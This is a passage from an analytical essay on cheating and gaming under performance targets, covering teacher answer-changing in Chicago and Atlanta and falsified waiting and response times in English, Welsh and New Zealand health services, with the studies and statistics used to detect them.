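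These are at most weak signs that poor teaching leads to cheating. They are averages for whole schools, and in a school full of young teachers, the teacher who cheats may be one of the older ones. In the raw figures, suspect classes were in schools where 11.1% of teachers were under 30, compared with 11.4% across all classes, so the link with age appears only after adjusting for other differences. Graduates of prestigious colleges may also find it easier to get another job, which would leave them with less at stake, or they may be better at hiding their cheating.

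### Weak pupils or weak teachers

The main finding relies on prior achievement, which describes the pupils, and even a gifted teacher has a shortfall if her class arrives far behind. The finding therefore doesn't support the conclusion that bad teachers cheat because they can't get results honestly. But if weaker teachers also tend to have weaker classes, low teaching ability would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require following the same teacher from a strong class to a weak one, which Jacob and Levitt couldn't do because they didn't know who the teachers were.

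The retest is closer to a measure of teaching, because it shows how much pupils had gained without the cheating. Pupils of the "bad teachers" gained about half the usual amount, but the way Jacob and Levitt chose this group makes a poor result nearly inevitable. They picked classes with suspicious answers and an unremarkable official gain. If a class's official gain is about average and part of it is fake, the real part has to be below average.

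The opposite bias affects the classes most likely to have cheated. Jacob and Levitt chose these classes partly for their large gains, and some of them would have had large honest gains. They give this as the probable reason why the group's honest gain in maths, at 19.3, was above the citywide official average of 16.9. They also consider whether good teachers cheat more, but doubt it because their earlier work found cheating concentrated in low-achieving schools and classrooms. That isn't a convincing reply, since good teachers can work in low-achieving schools.

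Combining the two groups should cancel some of the bias. When the groups are weighted by number of classes, the suspected cheats had average honest gains of about 11 points in reading and 15 in maths, compared with 12.2 for the random classes. On these figures, they look like fairly ordinary teachers. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers and district staff chose the mix of the two groups, and partly because cheating in 2001 would make the honest gains look too small.

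None of the four classes that callers had accused of cheating looked suspicious enough to qualify for either group of suspected cheats. Their reading gain fell from 26.2 to 19.4 on the retest, which suggests some cheating, but 19.4 was still well above average. Four classes are too few to prove anything, but we would expect a few like these if some capable teachers cheat moderately and leave little trace.

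Some of the pressure may also have come from sympathy. Ferrer Esteban (2013), in *Rationale and incentives for cheating in the standardised tests*, found that Italian teachers were more likely to cheat in socially homogeneous classes, and that the cheating largely helped disadvantaged pupils, as if it were a form of community support. A Chicago teacher who altered answers to save a child from repeating a year would look the same in the data as one who did so out of fear for her job. If sympathy were the main motive, though, we would expect more help for the bottom quartile.

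Cheating may not require formal stakes either. Gustafsson and Nuga Deliwe (2017), in *Rotten apples or just apples and pears?*, applied the fourth measure to tests that sixth graders took in southern and eastern Africa in 2000 and 2007. The organisers promised schools anonymity and no penalties for low scores. Schools with poorer pupils were still more likely to show patterns consistent with cheating. Perhaps the staff didn't believe the promise, as almost none of the schools had taken part before.

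Gustafsson and Nuga Deliwe also warn that this measure can't cleanly separate cheating from a class having learned some topics unusually well. If poorer schools cover the syllabus more patchily, the measure could flag them even when no one cheated. The rise in Chicago after 1996 is stronger evidence than a gap between rich and poor schools, because a permanent difference between those schools can't explain a sudden change.

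### Cheats the method would miss

Jacob and Levitt tested how much cheating their method missed by altering real answers from fifth-grade classes in 1993 and checking whether it detected the alterations. To simulate crude cheating, they changed the answers on a block of consecutive questions to the right ones. For careful cheating, they changed every other wrong answer for randomly chosen pupils. They also simulated an excellent teacher, whose pupils improved on the questions they had nearly mastered and kept 80% of the gain.

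| Questions changed, share of class | Crude cheat caught | Careful cheat caught | Good teacher wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, a quarter | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 3, half | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 6, half | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| 6, all | 87% | 86% | 17% |
| 9, all | 89% | 91% | 37% |

Teachers who changed only a few answers usually escaped detection, so the estimate of 4 to 5% is probably too low. Cheating carefully helped teachers avoid detection most when they cheated moderately, and made almost no difference once they had changed six answers per pupil. The suspected cheats are therefore mostly teachers who changed many answers. Good teachers were seldom mistaken for cheats unless their results were extraordinary. Only about one classroom in 1,000 had average gains as large as those in the last row.

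This detection bias would tend to hide skilled cheats, but it also hides some very weak teachers. Jacob and Levitt think the method misses so much because scores are volatile, and a class that has learned little doesn't stand out even after a modest boost. Horn, in *Catching Cheaters in Hungary*, makes the same point about score swings as a sign of cheating. A teacher who cheats just enough to cancel a fall leaves no swing. A change of teacher or classmates can also cause a swing without any cheating. Horn was adapting the method to Hungary's national tests, where pupils write in pen and teachers can't alter the papers afterwards, so any cheating probably happens during the test.

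Detection may also depend on how strong the class is. A run of correct answers to hard questions looks suspicious in a weak class but could be genuine in a strong one, so part of the gap between weak and strong classes may only reflect how easily cheating is detected in each. That wouldn't explain why the gap widened after 1996, unless cheating became subtler in strong classes or more blatant in weak ones. More blatant cheating in weak classes is quite possible, because a frightened teacher might change ten answers where she used to change three. In that case the reforms led teachers who already cheated to cheat more, which would still be an effect of pressure.

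The best-supported finding is that higher stakes increased falsification where pupils were short of the target. The retest also makes it hard to argue that falsification takes much skill, because many classes that had left obvious traces lost their gains. The Chicago data don't show that cheats were worse teachers than their colleagues. They also can't show whether better forgers cheated more when teachers faced the same shortfall, because nobody measured forging skill and the best forgers are the most likely to be missing from the data.

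## Orders and fear in the Atlanta schools scandal

Jacob and Levitt showed that cheating in Chicago rose where pupils were short of the target, but they couldn't see what teachers and principals said to each other. The main source on Atlanta, the Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011), draws on more than 2,100 interviews and records who told whom to change answers. Its evidence is much weaker for comparing those who cheated with those who didn't.

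### How the targets worked

Beverly Hall became Atlanta's superintendent in 1999 and introduced annual targets for every school. Most of the targets concerned the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test, a multiple-choice exam that all Georgia's public schools gave each spring. The state classified pupils as not meeting, meeting or exceeding its standards. Federal law mainly required schools to get pupils up to the "meets" level, while Atlanta also wanted more of them to exceed it. Heather Vogell, who covered the story for the city's newspaper, told PBS NewsHour that the district's targets were harder to meet than the state and federal ones.

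The district's administrators worked out the targets with an outside consultant, and the school board approved them. If 60% of last year's fourth graders had met the maths standard, this year's target might be 63%, even if this year's fourth graders were a weaker group. Low-scoring schools had to improve more each year than high-scoring ones.

A school that met at least 70% of its targets earned a bonus of $50 to $2,000 for every employee, including bus drivers. Its staff sat on the floor of the Georgia Dome at the district's compulsory annual celebration, while staff from other schools sat in the top tiers. Hall said she would replace any principal who hadn't met targets within three years, and she replaced 90% of principals during her tenure. Principals in turn threatened teachers with dismissal, bad evaluations or a "professional development plan", which was supposed to help teachers but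 was seen by many as a punishment. At one elementary school, the principal made a teacher crawl under a table in a staff meeting because that teacher's pupils had scored badly.

The investigators thought that the bonuses gave staff little reason to cheat and that fear of dismissal and public ridicule mattered far more.

### Erasures and confessions

After newspaper reports of suspicious scores, a state agency had the test company CTB McGraw-Hill check the 2009 answer sheets for erasures. Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from strings of answers, but the company's scanners could detect erasures and whether they changed an answer from wrong to right. The company flagged a class if its average number of wrong-to-right erasures was more than three standard deviations above the state average for that grade and subject.

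Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015) explain in *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* that the company divided the standard deviation by the square root of the class size because the averages of small classes vary more by chance. If the standard deviation for individual pupils were 2 erasures, this would give 2/5, or 0.4, for a class of 25. The company would then flag the class if its average was more than 1.2 erasures above the state's.

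The investigators put the odds of a class reaching three standard deviations above the average by chance at one in 370. They probably underestimated how often this happens, since the company flagged 1% of classes in 2009 and 4.3% in 2010 at Morris Brandon Elementary, the only school they positively cleared. But many Atlanta classes were between 20 and 50 standard deviations above the average, which chance can't plausibly explain. The company flagged more than 20% of classes in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

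The investigators examined 56 schools and found cheating in 44. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and obtained 82 confessions. They also found signs of organised misconduct as far back as 2001.

These totals include some fairly weak cases. According to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), the 38 principals were either involved in the cheating or should have known about it. In eight schools, the principal is the only person named. The confessions include two from Jackson Elementary, where teachers said they read the questions aloud dramatically and might have given away answers by accident.

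Counting erasures also fails to detect teachers who help pupils during the test. Sass and colleagues found that in the first and second grades, where teachers read the questions aloud, the number of answers pupils got right before any erasing fell sharply in 2010, when state monitors were present, but changed little in higher grades. The comparison covers fewer than a fifth of the district's schools, but it suggests that a good deal of the cheating in the youngest classes produced no erasures.

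### Parks Middle School

Parks Middle School had about 500 pupils, 94% of them from low-income families, and the authorities had classed it as needing improvement eight years in a row. Christopher Waller became its principal in autumn 2005. Seven teachers later confessed to cheating, and by their accounts Waller first approached two of them in 2006. He asked one whether he could "get into something undetected" and gave him a key to the room where the tests were kept. The teacher cut the plastic wrapping with a razor blade, copied the papers and resealed it with a lighter. Colleagues used the copies to give pupils answers, and after each day's testing a small group changed wrong answers to right ones.

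The testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so they had to get him out of the building. Waller once took him to a "retirement lunch", and another year held an after-school dance so that teachers could stay late without arousing suspicion. When the coordinator noticed that things in his office had moved, the teacher with the key began photographing the room before touching anything. These precautions took some skill and fooled the coordinator, but they did not disguise the erasures. In 2009 the test company flagged 89.5% of classes at Parks, the highest share in Georgia.

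Teachers told the investigators that Waller would walk past saying he needed the numbers, and that he punished people who didn't do as he asked. One said she cheated because she felt her "back was up against a wall". A teacher who refused to take part said Waller shut her out of meetings. Another said he denied her a promotion because she wouldn't join his "team". Waller also gave one teacher $1,000 in cash because her class had the highest pass rate.

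One of the teachers whom the investigators believed to have changed answers in 2009 had no flagged classes of her own. If the witnesses were right about her, she was changing answers for other teachers' classes. An order would explain that more easily than a shortfall in her own class would.

Waller denied causing or taking part in any cheating, but he had gained a good deal from the results. In a single year, the share of eighth graders who met the maths standard rose from 24% to 86%. Hall praised Parks as a model, and when Waller threatened to leave, a charitable foundation that supported the school paid him $10,000 on top of his salary.

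### How cheating raised the next target

Because targets depended on past results, every false gain made the next target harder to reach honestly. Suppose 60% of a school's pupils can meet the standard each year, and the target rises by three points whenever the school reaches it. If the first target is 63%, staff have to fake 3 points in the first year, 6 in the second and 15 in the fifth. In the fixed-target model, faking 15 points costs 25 times as much as faking 3. If staff stop in the fifth year, results fall 12 points from the year before, so the school misses its target and the drop may expose the earlier fakes.

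Cheating by staff at other schools also caused some of the shortfall at Parks. The middle school took children from three elementary schools, and the investigators found cheating at all three. A Parks maths teacher said that many of these children arrived with good state results but then scored at first-grade level on the middle school's own assessment. According to a 2006 complaint, Waller told staff that the elementary schools were cheating and that Parks would keep looking bad unless it cheated too.

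The group changing answers at Parks grew from two teachers in 2006 to at least seven in 2009, as we would expect if each year needed more faking than the last. But one of those teachers thought Waller had become greedy, and the school's first results partly support her view. A principal who only wanted to avoid missing a target would have a reason to fake as little as possible, since a high score raises the next target. The 62-point rise in maths was far larger than the usual yearly increase. Parks was a weak school and may have had steep targets, and the teachers may not have kept count of the answers they changed. Even so, fear of missing a target seems unlikely to account for the whole rise.

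### Fear, obedience and prestige

In six of the 44 schools, the investigators found that teachers had cheated but did not name the principal. At one of these, Grove Park Elementary, a teacher told pupils a week before the test that if she said to check their answers, they had got something wrong. A colleague who admitted prompting pupils said she felt pressure from the "system" and the administration to raise scores. Nothing indicates that anyone ordered either of them to cheat. The two teachers fit the simple pressure hypothesis best, since they had results to worry about and could cheat without help.

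Large-scale erasing usually needed more cooperation. The test company flagged at most about 26% of classes in those six schools. Investigators named the principal in every school that had a higher share and where they found cheating. Principals could open locked rooms, choose who handled the papers and keep other staff away, so it makes sense that the worst cases involved them. However, the investigators sometimes treated a high erasure count as evidence that a principal had failed to supervise the test, and this practice would itself produce some of the pattern.

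Teachers in schools where the cheating was organised often said they were following orders. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported that one teacher told investigators the district was "run like the mob" and that she cheated because she feared retaliation if she didn't. The target itself may hardly matter to someone in that position.

Leaders could gain prestige and money without changing any answers themselves. A national association named Hall superintendent of the year in 2009. The investigators wrote that she received tens of thousands of dollars in bonuses based on reported results, while Good Morning America put the sum in the hundreds of thousands. The investigators concluded that she knew or should have known about the cheating, a weaker finding than that she ordered it. *A Cheating Scandal Rocked Atlanta* (Mitchell, 2017) reported that Hall denied this and died in 2015 before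 standing trial.

Much of the evidence against senior managers concerns how they treated complaints. In 2009 a test monitor wrote on an official form that he had seen teachers pointing out answers. He said an area director, who supervised a group of schools, made him fill in new forms without those notes. When he reported that pupils at another school had said their teacher gave them answers, she put a reprimand in his file. Managers who respond like this discourage staff from being honest and make it safer to cheat, even if they never tell anyone to do so.

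Whether subordinates were to blame became a central issue in court. A grand jury indicted about 35 educators in 2013, and many made plea deals. Twelve went to trial, according to WSB Radio. Their lawyers argued that they were pawns in a scheme run by their supervisors, but in April 2015 the jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering, Education Week (2015) reported. It acquitted one teacher. The convictions don't settle why people cheated, because someone who joins a conspiracy out of fear can still be guilty of it.

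The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the judge sentenced three area directors to seven years in prison, then reduced this to three. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal* reports that a first-grade teacher received one year. By the end of June 2024, the last five defendants, including that teacher and two of the area directors, had agreed to drop their appeals and apologise to Atlanta's pupils. In return they avoided prison, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that they still had to complete their probation and community service. Another defendant had served time in prison, and that defendant's lawyer told WSB-TV that the main cheats had gone unpunished.

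### How far pressure explains it

Erroll Davis, who took over from Hall as interim superintendent, rejected the investigators' explanation. He said he didn't know what made people cheat, but "it is not pressure to perform that does that". *State Investigation Reveals Widespread Cheating in Atlanta Schools* (Samuels, 2011) also quotes the school board's chair, who pointed out that the accused were a few among 6,000 or more employees. Most people who worked under Hall were never accused, so pressure can't be a sufficient explanation, though it could still have made cheating much more likely.

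Those who confessed had a reason to blame pressure, because a frightened subordinate attracts more sympathy than someone who cheated to look good. Confessing was also fairly safe, since the governor had said that teachers who told the truth should not face prosecution. The investigators had no systematic way to compare the pressure that cheaters described with the pressure that honest teachers felt.

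Teachers who said they had refused to cheat at Parks didn't need an excuse, but they described the same threats as those who gave in. An anonymous letter to Hall in January 2006 accused Waller of trying to intimidate teachers into cheating on that spring's test. The writer, who turned out to be a teacher at the school, may have had her own quarrel with him, but she wrote the letter years before any state investigation. The teachers who cheated at Parks therefore didn't invent the story of coercion to excuse themselves.

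The 12 schools where the investigators found no cheating seem like a useful comparison because they had the same superintendent and system of targets. The table covers 11 of them.

| School | Classes flagged, 2009 | Classes flagged, 2010 | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crim | 33.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Carson | 30.0% | closed | 21 |
| C.W. Hill | 29.4% | closed | 1 |
| Cascade | 28.8% | 1.9% | 14 |
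| Heritage | 28.2% | 9.3% | 18 |
| Adamsville | 27.8% | 1.9% | 11 |
| Herndon | 20.4% | 1.9% | 14 |
| Williams | 20.4% | closed | 0 |
| Bolton | 15.9% | 4.5% | 10 |
| Morningside | 3.2% | 4.9% | 5 |
| Morris Brandon | 1.0% | 4.3% | 6 |

Most of these schools were unproven cases, and some probably did cheat. Crim had only one class taking the test. Carson, C.W. Hill and Williams had closed, and at C.W. Hill one class had been 25 standard deviations above the state average. At Cascade, Adamsville and Herndon, erasures almost disappeared in 2010, just as they did in schools where teachers confessed. These schools mainly lacked a witness willing or able to say what had happened. Morningside and Morris Brandon differ because they had few suspicious erasures to begin with.

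The twelfth school, Harper Archer Middle School, had about 24% of its classes flagged. Its principal until 2009, Michael Milstead, had complained at a meeting in 2008 that children were arriving from elementary school with high scores and poor skills. His area director berated him for speaking up and later told him the district no longer needed him, and he resigned. The director also told Harper Archer's teachers to visit Parks and see how it got such good results. Because of the erasures at Harper Archer, it is uncertain whether Milstead prevented cheating there.

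Schools that the investigators never examined make a better comparison, because most had few flagged classes. Sass and colleagues found that these schools generally had far fewer pupils from low-income families, so many probably had smaller shortfalls. But a number had pupils much like those in the investigated schools, so similar pupils and the same targets did not always lead to mass erasing. Sass and colleagues suggest that leadership, school culture or the quality of teaching may have made the difference, but they didn't test which. Some of these schools may also have cheated in ways that erasures would not show.

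One principal's transfer suggests that a person with authority can bring cheating to a school that had shown little sign of it. At Cook Elementary, the test company flagged 40.7% of classes in 2009, and investigators found direct evidence that the principal had coordinated the cheating. The district then moved him to BEST Academy, where the share of flagged classes rose from 3.9% to 19.4%, while Cook's fell to 5%. State monitors were watching Cook that year, which alone could explain the fall, but the rise at BEST is harder to explain without the new principal. Still, this is a single case, and other things may have changed at BEST because it was a new school.

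Access also mattered. Hall was still superintendent in spring 2010, but publicity and monitors made cheating riskier, and the share of flagged classes at Parks fell to 4%. Sass and colleagues found that scores in the investigated schools were then about half a standard deviation lower than those in the flagged classes a year earlier. A fall that large after a crackdown suggests that many pupils had been well short of their reported results.

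### The pupils and their teachers

Teachers mostly changed the answers of weaker pupils. Sass and colleagues used pupils' 2010 scores as a measure of ability and found that, in flagged classes, those with lower scores had more wrong-to-right erasures. In 2013, when there was no longer evidence of cheating, erasures hardly varied with ability. Teachers may have chosen pupils near a cutoff, as some seem to have done in Chicago, but a teacher who fixed every mistake would produce the same pattern, because weak pupils have more wrong answers to correct.

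Sass and colleagues estimate that 7,064 of the 11,553 pupils in flagged classes had answers altered in at least one subject. They counted pupils whose wrong-to-right erasures in a subject exceeded the 95th percentile for 2013. Some pupils whose answers were not altered would also exceed that threshold, while pupils whose teachers gave them answers before or during the test might not.

They then compared later results for affected and unaffected pupils with similar backgrounds and the same 2010 score. In reading and English, the affected pupils did worse by roughly a quarter to a half of a normal year's progress in middle school. In maths, pupils who had been in the first two grades did worse, but older ones showed no clear effect. Attendance and behaviour barely changed. The lost progress could come from pupils missing out on remedial help, or from teachers putting in less effort because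 they knew they could falsify the scores. It could also reflect differences between the pupils that the researchers couldn't measure. Mitchell reported that by 2017 efforts to help the affected pupils were still falling short.

None of this shows whether the teachers who cheated were bad at teaching. Sass and colleagues studied what happened to pupils and did not measure how effective the implicated teachers had been. Education Next's *Campbell’s Law, Cheating, and Atlanta’s NAEP Score Gains* reports that the district also made remarkable gains on low-stakes national tests, so teaching in Atlanta may have improved while staff were falsifying the state results. But citywide gains don't show whether the teachers who changed answers contributed to them.

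## Hospital waiting-time targets and the effect of sanctions

Atlanta's investigators couldn't compare the city's schools with similar ones whose staff faced no threat of punishment. British hospitals come closer to allowing a comparison of this kind. England, Scotland and Wales began to set their own health policies around 1999, and only England then attached serious penalties to long waits.

### Star ratings

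Patients in the National Health Service (NHS) who need a non-urgent operation wait first to see a specialist and then for admission to hospital. In 2000 the government promised to cut the maximum wait for admission in England from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, in yearly steps. From 2001 to 2005 it also published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals. Six of the nine key targets behind the rating concerned waiting times, according to *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009). Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control. Twelve trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

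Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the health secretary called the 12 trusts the "dirty dozen". Ordinary staff also felt the effects. Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

Wales had waiting-time targets too, but its government tolerated breaches, did not publicise them and published no ranking. Many people in the Welsh service believed that hospitals which failed got extra money. Health spending per head rose at a similar rate in both countries, so funding explains little of the difference between them. But the Welsh targets were also easier. By 2005 they allowed waits of 78 weeks for an operation, compared with 26 in England. English hospitals therefore faced higher stakes, and many were also further from meeting their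 targets, so the comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

### England compared with Wales and Scotland

Besley and colleagues counted the patients waiting at 159 English and 12 Welsh trusts at the end of each quarter from June 1999 to March 2006. They estimated each target's effect as the change in the number of long waits in England when the target took effect, minus the change in Wales. For example, if long waits fell from 150 to 50 at an English trust and rose from 150 to 200 at a Welsh one, the estimated effect would be a fall of 150: the English fall of 100 plus the rise of 50 that the English trust avoided. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed similar paths, apart from a steady difference in trend.

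| English limit | In force from end of March | Length of wait affected | Patients waiting that long at the median English trust, June 1999 | Estimated change per trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2001 | over 18 months | 0 | −192 |
| 15 months | 2002 | 15 to 18 months | 33 | −191 |
| 12 months | 2003 | 12 to 15 months | 153 | −194 |
| 9 months | 2004 | 9 to 12 months | 406 | −273 |

Some of the falls are larger than the number of patients at the start because they include growth in long waits that occurred in Wales but not in England. By the time each limit took effect, hardly anyone in England was waiting longer than it allowed.

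Hospitals achieved part of this by making other patients wait longer. The number of people waiting between three and nine months rose by about 770 per trust relative to Wales after the 18-month limit came in, and by about another 490 after the 15-month limit. Besley and colleagues estimate that the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter without this reshuffling, which had stopped by the fourth year. They call it gaming, but it is arguably closer to neglect, like the eye clinic's cancelled follow-up appointments.

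Ambulance services provide a cleaner test of stakes, because England and Wales set them the same target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes by 2001. Only three English ambulance trusts managed this in 2000–01. England's star ratings covered ambulances from 2002, and by 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts reported meeting the target. Wales kept missing it, and its government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%. English trusts barely improved their eight-minute response rate for less urgent calls, which didn't count towards their star ratings. An official audit criticised the Welsh service's leadership and ageing vehicles, so poor management may explain part of its failure. But Bevan and Hamblin note that some English services had started in a similar state and recovered.

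Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, where sanctions were weak. The average wait for an operation in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait at the 90th percentile fell by 55 days. Much of this came from extra work, since English hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients. The researchers found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from other care. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay didn't change, and the death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%.

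They found no convincing evidence that urgent patients waited longer. The share of urgent cases admitted within two weeks fell in England relative to Scotland, but this relative decline began before the policy. The finding is compatible with the Welsh comparison if hospitals mainly delayed routine patients who would otherwise have had a moderate wait.

LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* reports that Scotland later caught up with England by holding its hospitals more firmly to their targets. It also mentions that Gwyn Bevan, who co-wrote three of the main studies of the regime, helped develop the star ratings while working for the health inspectorate. He was therefore not a neutral observer, although he has also written much of what we know about how people gamed the ratings.

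### Pile-ups at the limit

Because ambulance response times depend on traffic and distance, the number of arrivals per minute should fall fairly smoothly after its peak, with only slightly fewer in the minute after eight minutes than in the minute before. If a service records many arrivals at just under eight minutes and very few at just over, someone has probably altered the records.

The inspectorate, then called the Commission for Health Improvement, used a statistical test to look for falsified response times. It fitted a line to the number of calls recorded at each point between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, then extended the line to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. If the line predicts 400 calls and the service recorded 150, about 250 are missing, most likely because staff gave them a time inside the eight-minute limit.

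The inspectors concluded that staff had "corrected" times by hand in about a third of English ambulance trusts. The corrections improved a trust's result by at most about 6 percentage points, while some trusts had improved by up to 20 since 1999, so most of the reported gain at those trusts seems to have been real. At one service, the times clustered at every whole minute, not just at eight, because staff had rounded them. A cluster at the eight-minute limit is evidence of gaming only if there are no similar clusters at other minutes.

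Ambulance trusts could also game the target lawfully, because each decided for itself which calls were life-threatening. Bevan and Hood report that the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues had reclassified calls according to how quickly an ambulance could get there, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. There were also claims that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time. That would raise the percentage without falsifying any figures, but it would leave rural patients worse off.

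Pile-ups at the four-hour limit in emergency departments are harder to interpret. When a patient has been there for three hours and 50 minutes, staff can hurry to finish the treatment, which is what the target was for. They can also move the patient to another room or enter a false time. Bevan and Hood report a peak at four hours that was much less pronounced than the one in the ambulance data.

Other evidence is harder to explain innocently. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time, which delayed the start of the recorded wait and kept the ambulances from answering other calls. Doctors also reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when the government was measuring waits. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients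 in a national survey said they had been. Patients may misremember or count from a different starting point, but a 19-point gap is large.

### Audits of waiting lists

In December 2001 the National Audit Office reported improper waiting-list adjustments at nine trusts. A minister's written answer in Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary proceedings, gives dates for eight of the trusts. The adjustments lasted from 1996 to November 2000 at the St Bartholomew's and The London trust, from September 1998 to July 2001 at Salford Royal, and for a month at University College.

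Several of these cases began before the star ratings existed, so improper adjustment didn't depend on the ratings. Hospitals were already under political pressure over waiting lists. Public Finance's *Waiting time targets put before urgent operations* (2001) reported that almost 300 of the 558 consultants the auditors contacted said they would treat patients out of clinical order to help meet the targets. About 20% said they had done so frequently in 1999–2000.

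After the scandal, the government promised to dismiss any manager who deliberately distorted waiting figures. It also asked the Audit Commission, which audited NHS bodies in England, to make spot checks. Between June and November 2002 the commission visited 41 trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three of the 41, or about 7%. In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets, but they warn that nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings.

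The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* recommended investigating trusts that had suspended more than 10% of their patients from the list and still had more than 2% waiting over a year. Thirteen trusts met both conditions. This is a sensible way to find struggling hospitals that may be hiding their problems, but it would miss a trust that had gamed the target successfully by suspending so many patients that it no longer appeared to have long waits. Cases found this way would therefore make manipulation seem more typical of failing hospitals than it really was.

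Being caught didn't always stop the gaming. A later audit found that control-room staff at Wiltshire's ambulance trust had changed the response times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had identified the trust as one of the worst offenders up to three years before, and its leadership had changed at least twice since. This suggests the practice didn't depend on one unusually dishonest manager.

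### Harm to patients

Researchers disagree about whether the targets damaged other parts of patients' care. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman studied the four-hour emergency target at all 155 English hospital trusts. They found that waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the predicted harmful side effects.

In a 2018 study of 161 trusts, Elkomy and Cookson found that those with shorter average waits for planned care had more patients return to hospital within 28 days, which may mean that they had sent some home too early. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the Office of Health Economics, which Cookson later led, reports that shorter waits were also associated with larger patient-reported health gains.

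The two studies concern different targets, so they don't directly contradict each other. Elkomy and Cookson's results are associations, and differences between hospitals' patients could explain some of them. The OHE summary suggests that some hospitals shortened waits by becoming more efficient, such as by using day surgery, while others freed beds by discharging people early. If the less efficient hospitals chose early discharge, this would support the idea that agents distort their work when they can't meet a target properly. But an average relationship across 161 trusts doesn't show which hospitals used which method.

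Looking for harm to patients is also a poor way to detect falsified times. If a nurse records a stay of four hours and ten minutes as three hours and 59 minutes, the patient is no worse off, and no study of deaths or readmissions would detect the change. Kelman and Friedman's finding is therefore good news about patient care, but we can't use it to judge whether the recorded times were accurate.

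### Which hospitals gamed

Propper and colleagues provide the best English evidence on shortfall. For the end of each quarter, they calculated the share of patients on a hospital's waiting list who would exceed the limit unless treated within three months. They called this the distance from target. It is an imperfect measure of shortfall, since a hospital with a high share could still treat everyone in time if it had spare operating theatres.

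They also looked at two ways for patients to leave the list without being treated at that hospital. A hospital could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable, and the time they spent suspended didn't count. It could also remove patients, for example because they had died or had the operation elsewhere. For each extra percentage point of distance from the target, admissions rose by about 0.8%, suspensions by 1.9% and removals by 2.7%. A hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure was about ten points further from the target than one at the 10th, and they estimated that it would admit 400 more patients a quarter, remove 180 more and suspend 70 more.

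The estimates compare each hospital with itself over time, so lasting differences in honesty or the quality of management can't explain them. They fit the pressure hypothesis well if the extra removals and suspensions were gaming, but some probably weren't. NHS staff validate a waiting list by checking whether the people on it still need treatment and removing those who don't, such as patients who have died. This makes the list more accurate, and a hospital close to breaking a limit has more reason to do it carefully.

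Propper and colleagues couldn't see which patients had left the list. Because mortality didn't rise with distance from the target, they concluded that the removals and suspensions were either better list management or too few to affect overall results. They acknowledged that some of the removed patients may never have received hospital treatment, which their measures would not detect. They also assumed that each extra point of pressure had the same proportional effect, so they didn't test whether hospitals with no hope of meeting the target gave up.

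A smaller study from New Zealand bears on that question. In 2009 its government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. The government published the results, and the health minister informally pressed chief executives whose hospitals did badly. These sanctions were milder than England's. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, compared four hospitals. Among stays recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should be exactly 360, the six-hour limit. A much larger share suggests that staff entered the limit instead of the real time.

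| Hospital | Within six hours before the target | Within six hours, late 2012 | Spending on the target per emergency visit | Excess of exact six-hour stays, 2009–10 | Excess of exact six-hour stays, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | $6.44 | high | very high |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | $15.14 | moderate | moderate |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | $17.42 | low | moderate |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | $32.32 | low | very high |

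The two hospitals that started closest to the target gamed more in the early years than the other two, although Tenbensel and colleagues had expected the worst performers to game most. The fixed-target model predicts this pattern if the other two hospitals were too far behind for gaming to be worthwhile.

Some hospitals may also have lacked the means to game the target. A hospital could stop the waiting-time clock by moving a patient to a short-stay unit, and Hospitals 3 and 4 gamed more after opening larger units in 2011. Hospital 2 had introduced its own six-hour target in 2008, so its staff had had more time to learn how to game one. Four hospitals are too few to separate these explanations.

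Neither size nor money distinguishes the hospitals that gamed heavily from the rest. Hospital 1 served the smallest population and spent the least, while Hospital 4 served one of the two largest and spent the most. Money seems to have affected how they gamed, since Hospital 1 put patients in ward corridors while Hospital 4 used its new unit.

Hospital 4 also counted patients it sent straight to the unit after a family doctor had referred them. By 2012, 24% of its recorded emergency patients were staying less than 15 minutes. If all of these were such referrals, the hospital could have reached 95% even if 6.6% of its other patients had overstayed, because 6.6% of the remaining 76% is 5% of the total.

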